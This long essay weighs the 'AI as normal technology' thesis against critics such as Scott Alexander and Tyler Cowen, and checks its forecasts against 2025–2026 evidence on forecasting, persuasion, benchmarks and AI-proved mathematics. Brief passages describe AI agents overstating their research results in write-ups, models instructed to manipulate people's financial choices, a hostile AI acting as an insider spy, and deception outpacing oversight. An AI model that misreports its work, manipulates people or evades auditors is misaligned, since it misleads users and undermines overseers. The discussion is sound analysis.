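Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly state their premise that diffusion "occurs over decades, not years," and concede that regulators could act too late if adoption were fast. They are clearer than most incrementalists about what would count against their view, and suggest watching how quickly people adopt new applications in tasks where mistakes have serious consequences.

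"AI as Normal Technology" mostly implies the warning-time premise. It comes closest to stating it when it claims that an AI would have to prove itself in less important work long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. A system that passed all those trials and then did serious damage would be evidence against the premise. The essay also relies on the premise when it declines to look past its own scenario, in which AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025 but people remain in control. It argues that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but not for computers, and that once its scenario arrives, "we will be able to better anticipate and prepare for whatever comes next". That is true only if the next stage doesn't follow too quickly, and the essay assumes it won't because it rejects the idea of a sudden takeoff in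 AI capabilities.

"AI as Normal Technology" also implicitly assumes that mistakes can be reversed. Its plan to shut down and redesign a misbehaving system assumes that someone can do so, and its advice on open models assumes that changing course later would help. Otherwise, the paper relies on containing damage rather than undoing it. It considers the possibility of a company so large that a failure of its AI could "take down civilization with it", and answers that governments should prevent such concentrations of power. A failed attempt to withdraw or contain a harmful AI would be evidence against the paper's argument.

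### Scott Alexander's six objections

The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), which disputes six claims. Scott Alexander, a doctor and essayist, wrote it for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. He also helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and soon far exceed human abilities.

Alexander argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious adopters of AI, while the boldest ones determine how fast it spreads. A hospital may take years to buy a sepsis predictor, but its doctors can open ChatGPT today without asking anyone. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used it in clinical decisions. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The 76%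 and 12% figures almost certainly cover different doctors or different uses, which supports the pair's complaint that people quote adoption statistics without asking how the AI is used. But that complaint doesn't answer Alexander's point about bold adopters. He cares most about AI companies, governments and armed forces, and a company that builds a model can start using it for its own research at once.

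He also doubts that there are fixed limits on how fast AI can progress. Some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so the decades that self-driving cars needed may only show that current AI learns inefficiently. A more efficient learner would need far fewer miles. But regulators would still need evidence that it was safe, and collecting that takes time no matter how quickly the car learned.

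Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent. They think AI should be compared with people who use AI, and they expect trained people to keep up in tasks such as forecasting elections. Alexander replies that size, like intelligence, has no single scale, yet a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. He sees no reason why the best possible performance should be close to the best that humans have achieved so far.

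His objection to control without alignment is, I think, the strongest of the six.

Ordinary security practices work against ordinary criminals, Alexander says, but an organization facing a foreign intelligence service also has to ask whether its own staff are spies. A very capable AI with hostile goals would be a similar opponent inside the organization. He accepts control as a way to gain time while AI is near human level. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard", which is plausible for the systems they have in mind but much less so for Alexander's.

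Alexander also rejects the category of speculative risk. He notes that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the prediction site Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of one before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. Someone who knew the future would give nuclear war or an AI catastrophe a probability of 0% or 100%. In early March 2020, many people dismissed the prospect of a COVID-19 pandemic because it rested on unproven assumptions. He takes Narayanan and Kapoor to be telling governments to set speculative risks aside, though he admits they never quite say so. They want research on such risks, but they advise against most of the measures that would matter if the research showed the risks to be serious.

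Finally, he objects to putting off work on distant dangers. Even if transformative AI were 50 years away, he argues, people would regret starting late, as they now do with climate change and antibiotic resistance.

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point, saying that he had mostly talked past them and mistaken the cruxes of the disagreement. Much of his case depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. They had barely mentioned it, because they think better technical design cannot remove the external obstacles to building and using powerful AI. Yet they concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. Recursive self-improvement therefore seems to be at least close to a crux. They also say that if they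 are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale, which is a good reason to keep some protection against that possibility.

The two sides disagree about whether an AI could become dangerous without first passing through slow institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks arise when someone deploys AI. But a company that uses a new model for its own research has deployed it, without needing approval from a hospital board or licensing agency. They can reply that the model would still have to gain power in the outside world. How reassuring that is depends on how good the defenses outside the company are by then.

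The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. The AI Futures Project post describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies" and endorses transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation. A later LessWrong post, *ai is not normal technology*, makes several of Alexander's points with newer evidence, though its author had not seen his essay at the time.

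### Resilience in 2026

People who don't share the program's optimism have also taken up resilience. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organization RAND, starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, failures combine in ways no one can foresee, so some accidents will happen whatever safety devices engineers install. Jackson expects AI agents to make this problem worse, because they act quickly and companies are adding them to systems that are already complex.

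Jackson describes four futures between extinction and limitless abundance, ranging from occasional small accidents to a "firestorm" of damage far greater than AI's benefits. He argues that countries that handle accidents well could overtake those that developed advanced AI first. In his illustration, a country that starts later but has 5% lower accident costs eventually pulls ahead.

A slightly more resilient rival that adopts AI later will soon overtake the leader only if AI's harms nearly cancel its benefits. As an invented example, suppose AI brings the leader benefits of 100 a year and costs of 95, and the rival starts five years later with the same benefits and 5% lower costs. The leader gains 5 a year and the rival 9.75, so the rival's total gain passes the leader's a little over ten years after the leader began. If the leader's costs are instead 50 a year and the rival's are still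 5% lower, this happens 105 years after the leader began.

Jackson's practical advice doesn't depend on that argument. People could keep some money in an account their AI agent can't reach. Firms could cap how many orders an agent can place per hour. Infrastructure operators could keep manual controls, and data centers could develop ways to stop one customer's misbehaving AI without cutting off everyone else. These measures fit the program's preference for defenses at the point of use and don't require AI to spread slowly.

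Resilience now has substantial funding, though less than the headline figure suggests. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to the developer of ChatGPT, has made an initial commitment of $25 billion, which covers both AI resilience and a program on life sciences and curing diseases. WTOP reported that the Foundation gave no time frame when it announced the commitment in October 2025. In March 2026, Bret Taylor, who chairs the Foundation's board, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programs. He did not say how much would go to resilience. The resilience program will begin with biosecurity, AI's effects on children, and the safety of AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor would recognize biosecurity as resilience, but making models safer by default is closer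 to the approach they consider insufficient.

The company made a separate $1 billion commitment in September 2026. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* offers subsidized cybersecurity models, training and technical support to people who protect essential services. The "AI as normal technology" program recommends giving defenders better AI. But if a large share of water and power companies came to depend on a single developer's models, that would recreate the monoculture that Narayanan and Kapoor warned about. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, which runs until December 10, 2026, concentrates on operators of life-saving services that can't afford much cybersecurity, and it seeks solutions beyond software. For instance, a pump that staff can run by hand keeps working no matter how good an attacker's AI is.

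The most urgent of these agendas is *Load-Bearing*, a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on December 3, 2026. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. As AI replaces workers, fewer people will be able to step in during a failure or reverse course afterwards, so the paper calls for safeguards now, before changes become prohibitively expensive. Its argument applies Collingridge's worry about entrenched technology to power grids and water systems.

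Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience partly because they think there is time to build it, whereas Pendleton and colleagues recommend it because they think time is short. If AI is already becoming essential to running the power grid, it is spreading quickly in the kind of high-consequence work where Narayanan and Kapoor predicted it would keep spreading slowly. This would be much stronger evidence against their prediction if the AI controls the flow of power than if it schedules maintenance.

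## How have the program's own predictions fared?

Narayanan and Kapoor have made several claims that people can already check. Two are in their April 2025 essay, and two more are in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement they published in Asterisk in November 2025 with three people who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Narayanan added another in a July 2026 keynote.

| Claim | Made in | Position in December 2026 |
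|---|---|---|
| AI will not clearly beat trained people at forecasting geopolitical events | April 2025 | Holding, but AI has drawn level |
| AI will not clearly beat trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest | April 2025 | No direct test, but related results count against it |
| AI may saturate existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | November 2025 | On course |
| AI will not independently discover new science by early 2029 | November 2025 | Wrong, if mathematics counts as science |
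| AI is nowhere close to creative leaps between fields | July 2026 | In doubt |

### Forecasting

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay predicts that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections. It argues that chance makes some error unavoidable, and that good human forecasters are already close to the lowest error possible. In chess, by contrast, a machine can far outperform any person through calculation.

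Metaculus runs a regular contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. The questions cover elections, geopolitics, business, sport and science. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer. Neither 2026 score is statistically distinguishable from a tie. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

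ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, so lower is better. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081, and the institute projected parity for late 2026. Parity probably arrived a little early, since the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, found several systems statistically level with the superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets.

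Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, disputed this. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores date from 2024 and come from people working largely alone, whereas teams consistently do better. The complaint is fair, and it matters here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams. Good Judgment also cited the large lead of Metaculus's professionals, but that lead had almost disappeared in the 2026 results.

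Good Judgment also suspects that the AI systems copy market prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked 527 ForecastBench forecasters, including the superforecasters' median forecast, and found that none had beaten the market price they were shown, after correcting for the number of tests. The people, the bots and the markets may all have come close to the limit of what anyone can predict, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or nearly everyone may have relied on the price.

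The prediction that AI would not outperform human forecasters still stands, since AI has at most drawn level with them, but the reasoning behind it looks weaker than it did in 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that heavy computation gives AI no decisive advantage in forecasting, because a trained team with fairly simple tools can get almost all the available accuracy. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) disagrees, drawing on his experience as a forecaster. He wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people, and he now works with an AI forecasting company. He says an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, the company's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

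Several more seasons of the bots staying level with the professionals will be good evidence for a limit, but if the bots pull clearly ahead, both the prediction and the reason for it will have failed. A fair test would have to specify which tools the human team may use, because a team that can look up the bot's answer is very unlikely to lose to it.

The contests also leave out some of the questions that matter most to governments. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks that AI already equals or beats the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but he lists conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, as a remaining challenge.

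### Persuasion

AI now beats expert human persuaders in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In one, people rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, were paid to research them and could win bonuses. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

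The researchers then let the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI still had an advantage. That advantage fell to zero when the researchers limited the AI to about 50 words per message and made it wait about a minute and a half before replying, as the debaters had done.

This could be read as partial support for Narayanan and Kapoor, since the AI was no better than a champion debater when limited to the same speed and length. But they had argued that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas, and it seems to matter a lot in persuasion, where a campaign or a fraudster has no reason to slow the AI down.

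Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers only persuading people to act against their own interest, and most of the new experiments don't test that. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a conversation with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points. Signing a petition requires almost no sacrifice, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an older test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), which also found AI better than people at appealing for donations, likewise distinguishes a small gift from a large personal sacrifice.

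The closest test is in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). Quiz takers earned money for correct answers while a persuader, either a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them toward a right or wrong answer. They followed Claude's misleading advice 45.7% of the time and the humans' 35.4%, so listening to the AI cost them more money. However, the human persuaders were ordinary online participants with no special training, Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, and the model dates from 2024.

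*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested models that researchers had told to manipulate people. Compared with a control condition, the models clearly changed what people did with money in finance, but not in health or public policy. The comparison does not show whether a skilled human manipulator would have done better.

Whether the prediction holds depends on what "against their own self-interest" means. If it includes people whom a persuader has misled about their interests, as in most fraud, the evidence leans against the prediction. If it includes only people who know they are harming themselves, human persuaders rarely succeed either, and it would take an extreme experiment to prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong. They did say their predictions needed more precise wording.

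### Benchmarks and new science

In the Asterisk statement, both camps wrote that by 2027 or 2028 AI might match or beat human experts on nearly all current benchmarks, even the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. They thought a single system might do this without being tuned for each task.

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, it reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every environment in it and that leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). On the standard setup Astra scored 70.3%, and Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Models therefore still have some room to improve on the standard setup, and the forecast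 doesn't come due for another year or two. It was unlikely to be proved wrong, because it called saturation only "possible", but it was a better guide than the March 2026 scores would have suggested.

The other forecast by the same authors, that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science", has done badly. It still looked reasonable as late as June 2026. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best AI had scored 6 out of 10 on a set of unseen research problems, below the level of top mathematicians.

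On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). On December 4, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). Both main results have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

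People were still involved in some of this work. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the Google DeepMind agents that proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, as Radar Digital reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (2026). But Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI's model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model did everything after people chose the problems.

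If mathematics counts as science, the forecast failed more than two years early, and the *AI 2027* team was wrong along with Narayanan and Kapoor. If "science" means learning by experiment, the question is still open. The essay argued that the need for experiments on people and organizations would limit how fast AI can add to knowledge, and a proof requires no such experiments.

### Reliability, creativity and AI research

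Narayanan and Kapoor have better evidence on whether organizations can depend on AI. In the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) described a study of models that three leading companies released over about 24 months. Accuracy rose sharply during that time, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

Two agents can be equally accurate but differ in reliability. If both are 70% accurate, one might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, while the other might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. A company could use the first agent for the tasks it can do, but would struggle to use the second for anything important. The researchers therefore also measured whether agents coped with small changes in their surroundings, could tell when they had made a mistake, and made mistakes that people could recover from.

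This is a plausible explanation for slow adoption, and it fits the Asterisk statement's modest forecast that an AI might not reliably book a flight to Paris even at the end of 2029. But the size of the improvement is hard to interpret without a starting point. A ten-point rise in a success rate removes two thirds of the failures if it starts from 85%, but only a fifth if it starts from 50%. The study also predates the models of autumn 2026.

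Narayanan also said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the sudden insights that let scientists connect unrelated fields, though he presented his explanation as a hypothesis and allowed for a few exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. Three months later, the exceptions were numerous and broad. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. On a longer list of 300 problems, only a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, which take persistence more than insight to find, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

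That doesn't show that any of the proofs connected distant fields, but it is a problem for Narayanan's explanation. He argues that AI does well where a computer can verify the answer, and that creativity is the clearest example of something nobody can verify. But a proof that takes great creativity to find can be checked without any.

Tests of AI doing AI research have been closer to what he expected. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two questions that researchers had already worked on but not published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude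 Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, and they already knew of the human method.

Three research problems are a small sample, and OpenAI's autumn proofs came from models stronger than those it had released. Still, these tests are the most relevant to recursive self-improvement, and in them AI was much better at running experiments than at deciding which were worth running.

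### What could refute the thesis?

Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a new breakthrough "shouldn't cause you to be more skeptical of our views", just as a disappointing product shouldn't make anyone more sympathetic to them. They predict that AI's effects will be slow even if capabilities advance quickly, so on their account the autumn proofs don't test their prediction.

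For their economic argument, this is a reasonable position. A proof about four-dimensional spheres doesn't reorganize a hospital.

Their safety argument is different and, according to the guide, largely separate. The essay argues that people can control advanced AI more easily if it is not much more capable than people who use AI, "especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern". But an AI that out-argues world champions might also out-argue the employee who audits it, so the persuasion results are a reason to be somewhat more skeptical of this half of the program.

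Narayanan and Kapoor also call their thesis "almost tautological", because its core is only that a long chain of events separates a more capable AI from its effects on society. That claim is almost impossible to refute, but almost no policy follows from it, because it would be true whether the chain took two years or forty, and their advice depends on its taking decades.

They have offered some ways to test the stronger claim. They told the *AI 2027* team that 2027 would look "pretty much like the world in 2025", which is too vague to score but would be hard to defend after a real upheaval. They accept that their view will have failed if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. They are also turning their agent leaderboard, HAL, into a warning system that reports when AI has become capable enough to transform a particular field. They write that such reports would test their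 claims about obstacles outside the technology much more severely. For example, if AI crossed the threshold in law and law firms looked much the same ten years later, that would strongly support those claims, but if the firms reorganized within two years, the forecast would seem to be mostly wrong.

The exception for recursive self-improvement is harder to apply. Narayanan says the framework holds "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity. But he points out that people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from automated tuning, which has existed for years, to replacing the entire worldwide community of AI researchers. He and Kapoor haven't said where in that range their framework stops applying, so if a company announced that its AI had built its own successor, nobody would know whether the exception applied.

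## Why do some economists say the AI transition cannot be planned?

Narayanan and Kapoor advise societies to adapt because they expect a slow transition. Some economists give similar advice because they think nobody can foresee the transition well enough to plan it. The best known is Tyler Cowen, a professor at George Mason University who writes the blog Marginal Revolution. His case draws on two older ideas in economics, one about uncertainty and one about where useful knowledge is found.

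### Uncertainty and dispersed knowledge

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. Champagne makers know roughly what share of their bottles will burst, so they can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Someone founding a company to sell a new kind of product has no past cases from which to estimate the odds. Knight thought profit was the reward for bearing this uncertainty.

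John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, revived the idea in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). Under radical uncertainty, people cannot list the possible outcomes or give them well-founded probabilities. Nobody could have estimated the chance that someone would invent the wheel, because anyone who understood the question would already have thought of it. Kay and King thought it misleading to put probabilities on pandemics, nuclear annihilation or rule by robots, but they did not tell governments to ignore these risks. Before COVID-19, they wrote that the world should expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist. They recommended plans that would hold up in many different futures.

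In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy runs on is local and short-lived, such as which cargo ship is about to sail half empty, and that no central office could collect it all in time to use it. Prices let people coordinate anyway. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users everywhere economize, though hardly any of them know why. A ministry that tried to decide how every workplace should use AI would face the problem Hayek described, because it wouldn't know what the nurses on a ward know about which forms matter and which ones nobody reads.

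This argument works much better against planning how people use AI than against controlling its worst dangers. The company that built and tested a new model has much of the knowledge about what it could do to a power grid. That knowledge isn't scattered among millions of people, and a government can demand it. Prices also do little to limit these dangers, because a company's customers don't pay for harm to strangers. Hayek himself accepted in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that prices don't make factory owners pay for their smoke.

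### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

Cowen set out his case in a blog post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), which The Free Press, an online magazine, reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. He didn't write it as a formal argument, but it comes to something like this:

1. Nobody can predict the medium-term or long-term effects of a radical new technology. No one managed it for printing or fossil fuels. (Stated.)
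2. Every specific scenario for AI is therefore unlikely, including human extinction. (Stated.)
3. Long arguments about the future make people too pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than a society that holds together. (Stated.)
4. The stable period that most living Americans grew up in is ending whatever they decide about AI, so they can't choose to keep things as they are. (Stated.)
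5. AI offers immense benefits and could help with other existential risks. (Stated.)
6. If the United States waits, China may take the lead, since no international agreement is within reach. (Stated.)
7. Whatever damage AI does, enough of society will survive to enjoy the benefits. (Implied.)

Conclusion: Americans should "take the plunge", while researchers keep working on making AI safe.

Premise 7 is a weak form of the reversibility premise. Cowen writes that printing helped bring about the wars of religion and spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, but that anyone replaying history would still want it. Accepting those harms for the sake of printing's benefits makes sense only because the wars ended. An AI accident that stopped short of catastrophe through luck alone would be evidence against the premise. The essay does not discuss warning time or the speed of diffusion.

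Premise 1 also makes premise 5 harder to defend. If nobody can see AI's longer-term effects, Cowen can't either, but he expects the good to "considerably outweigh the bad". He could answer that big technologies have mostly done more good than harm. But then he is estimating the odds from past cases, and the people he criticizes can do the same with comparisons of their own. He does allow that people can make imperfect short-term predictions, which might include predictions about China's plans for the next few years, but not about whether people will be glad in fifty years that America went ahead.

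### Does ignorance make it safe to go ahead?

Scott Alexander replied within days on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), he accused Cowen of reasoning that because nobody knows how AI will turn out, it will turn out fine. He argued that if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth, nobody should be comforted by having no idea what it would do.

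Alexander tried to find a version of Cowen's argument that worked. Cowen might have meant that no major invention has ever killed everyone, so AI probably won't either. Alexander objected that one could equally compare AI with the more intelligent human species that replaced their predecessors, which suggests that the danger is close to certain, and that Cowen had given no reason to prefer the first comparison. Cowen might instead have meant that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes. But by that reasoning, thinking up more harmless reasons for the starship's visit would make the starship safer.

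The second version is close to premise 2, and Alexander is right that it fails. Although every detailed story about the future is unlikely, many of them can share an ending. If 2,000 of 10,000 equally likely stories ended in extinction, each story would have a 0.01% chance and extinction would have a 20% chance.

Alexander's own rule for handling ignorance is also questionable. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. A person who knew nothing about AI would then give 50% to extinction, 50% to a golden age and 50% to a disappointing product, which adds up to 150%. Kay and King would see this as a good reason not to put numbers on such outcomes. But Alexander's objection doesn't depend on the rule, because it only requires that we can't conclude from ignorance that the danger is small.

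A commenter on the LessWrong post *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* pointed out that an engineer can often tell that a reactor design might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change society. Cowen's historical examples are about how societies change, so they give much less reason to doubt a technical argument that a particular kind of AI system would be hard to control.

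Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023) that Alexander had grossly misrepresented him. He said Alexander had left out Hayek, Knightian uncertainty and China, and ignored his "critical point that this is all happening anyway". He wrote that chatbots were already popular and cheap to run, that they had military uses, and that several institutions had built them. He also suggested that people can't make AI much safer until they see more progress.

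This is a better argument than the one Alexander attacked, because it compares going ahead with the realistic alternatives. If nobody can slow AI down, the size of the danger doesn't affect whether to try. Alexander's second reply, which Zvi Mowshowitz summarized in *AI #6: Agents of Change*, was that whether AI is dangerous and whether anyone can stop it are separate questions. China's coal plants were a real obstacle to dealing with climate change, but people kept trying and achieved quite a lot. Cowen's evidence was mainly that governments wouldn't ban a product millions of people already used, but a much stronger model that hasn't been released has no users to oppose a ban.

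Cowen's remark about needing to see more progress rests on the warning-time premise that problems show up while people can still fix them. It also fits Gans's model of learning by doing, in which an optimist who cannot reverse adoption should slow down. Cowen fits that description, since he is optimistic and says there is no turning back, but he may not welcome the conclusion. He can avoid it because the model assumes a planner who controls the pace of adoption, and he thinks nobody does.

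### The demand for a model

In an April 2023 Marginal Revolution post, Cowen asked for a refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk from AI is fairly high. He said none of the well-informed people he had asked could name one. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an "actual mathematical model" for AI X-Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him discussing this on the EconTalk podcast. He argued that anyone can look at the models for COVID and climate change, decide whether they like them and test them against data, but that after 20 years of serious discussion of AI risk, "there isn't a single model done". He accepted that this didn't make the fears wrong.

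Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, agreed that researchers had written too few formal papers but doubted that a model would be very informative. He wanted to show that the danger was a credible scientific hypothesis, which he thought should be enough to make people want to investigate it, whether they put the chance at 10% or 90%. One reader of the forum post built a simple model in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AI systems become better at deception than people are at oversight. The reader reported that Cowen agreed the model was cool but not actual evidence.

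Cowen's request for a written model makes sense if the aim is clarity, because the model would show which assumption produces the disaster, and critics could challenge that assumption. The request is odd, though, if the future is radically uncertain. Researchers could test a COVID model against new infections within weeks, but no comparable data exist for extinction. Cowen is also less demanding about the benefits of AI. In 2025 he wrote that standard models of economic growth would not give reliable answers about AI, and offered his own guess.

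Economists have since built models of AI and disaster, including Acemoglu and Lensman's and the one in Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper on extinction risk and growth that the newsletter *Faster, Please!* discusses. The 20% chance of serious harm in Acemoglu and Lensman's example is an assumption. A government could use their model to decide what to do about a danger of a given size, but Cowen was asking how large the danger is.

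### If growth is slow, is the danger smaller?

Two years after the original essay, Cowen stated the diffusion-speed premise in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025). He argued that human bottlenecks matter more as AI improves. For example, if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would still approve drugs at its old pace. He also used the O-ring model, in which the worst performer in a process sets the level of the whole. He argued that where AI is strong, the worst performers will soon be the people working with it.

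Cowen added that inefficient sectors tend to grow as a share of an economy, that electricity took up to forty years to spread, and that American growth has usually stayed near 2% a year. He guessed that AI would add half a percentage point to that rate. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits...* (2026) describes a keynote, posted in June 2026, that gives the same figure. Cowen also expects AI to change jobs and status radically without causing mass unemployment.

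He says that an extra half a point of annual growth, compounded, makes the world very different within a few decades. But after 30 years, an economy growing at 2.5% is only about 16% larger than one growing at 2%, a gain that ordinary growth delivers in seven or eight years. His guess is also hard to check soon, because growth often varies by more than half a point from one year to the next, though several years of growth above 5% would refute it.

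Slow growth would not settle the question of danger, though. The FDA can hold up a company that wants to sell a drug, but someone using AI to make a poison doesn't apply for approval. The Stanford economist Charles Jones accepts much of Cowen's picture and still worries. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, so tasks that only people can do will hold back growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws the same lesson from his paper. Jones thinks growth could eventually exceed 5% if AI automated nearly all the weak links, and he admits that nobody knows what automating intelligence will do. Yet he thinks the risk of catastrophe, for example from cyberattacks, biological agents or autonomous weapons, justifies spending money to reduce it. (Jones went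 to work for Anthropic in mid-2026, after finishing the paper.)

Cowen has kept to his position in 2026. In his March column for The Free Press, *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, he warned that America's enemies won't slow AI down even if its own government does. The journalist Matthew Yglesias reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026) that by September Cowen was challenging people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias replied that the advice he had heard from such people was mostly to buy, and that shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had done well. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy would buy much the same shares as someone who thinks it might then kill everyone. Share prices can therefore reflect how fast investors expect AI to advance, but they are very weak evidence about the risk of extinction, since no investor would survive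 to profit from predicting it.

### Economists who want to act now

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, released a statement titled *We Must Act Now*. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organized it. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) prints the full three-paragraph text. The signers say that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study this now and to build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed to steer AI" so that it complements people.

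Several of them treat uncertainty as a reason to act. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, Nobel laureate Michael Spence cites uncertainty about the size and timing of AI's effects as a reason for an "all hands on deck" effort. Korinek says that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Like Cowen, they don't know what the outcome will be, but they don't share his confidence that AI will spread slowly. They also seem to worry more about building the right institutions too late than about making mistakes by building them early.

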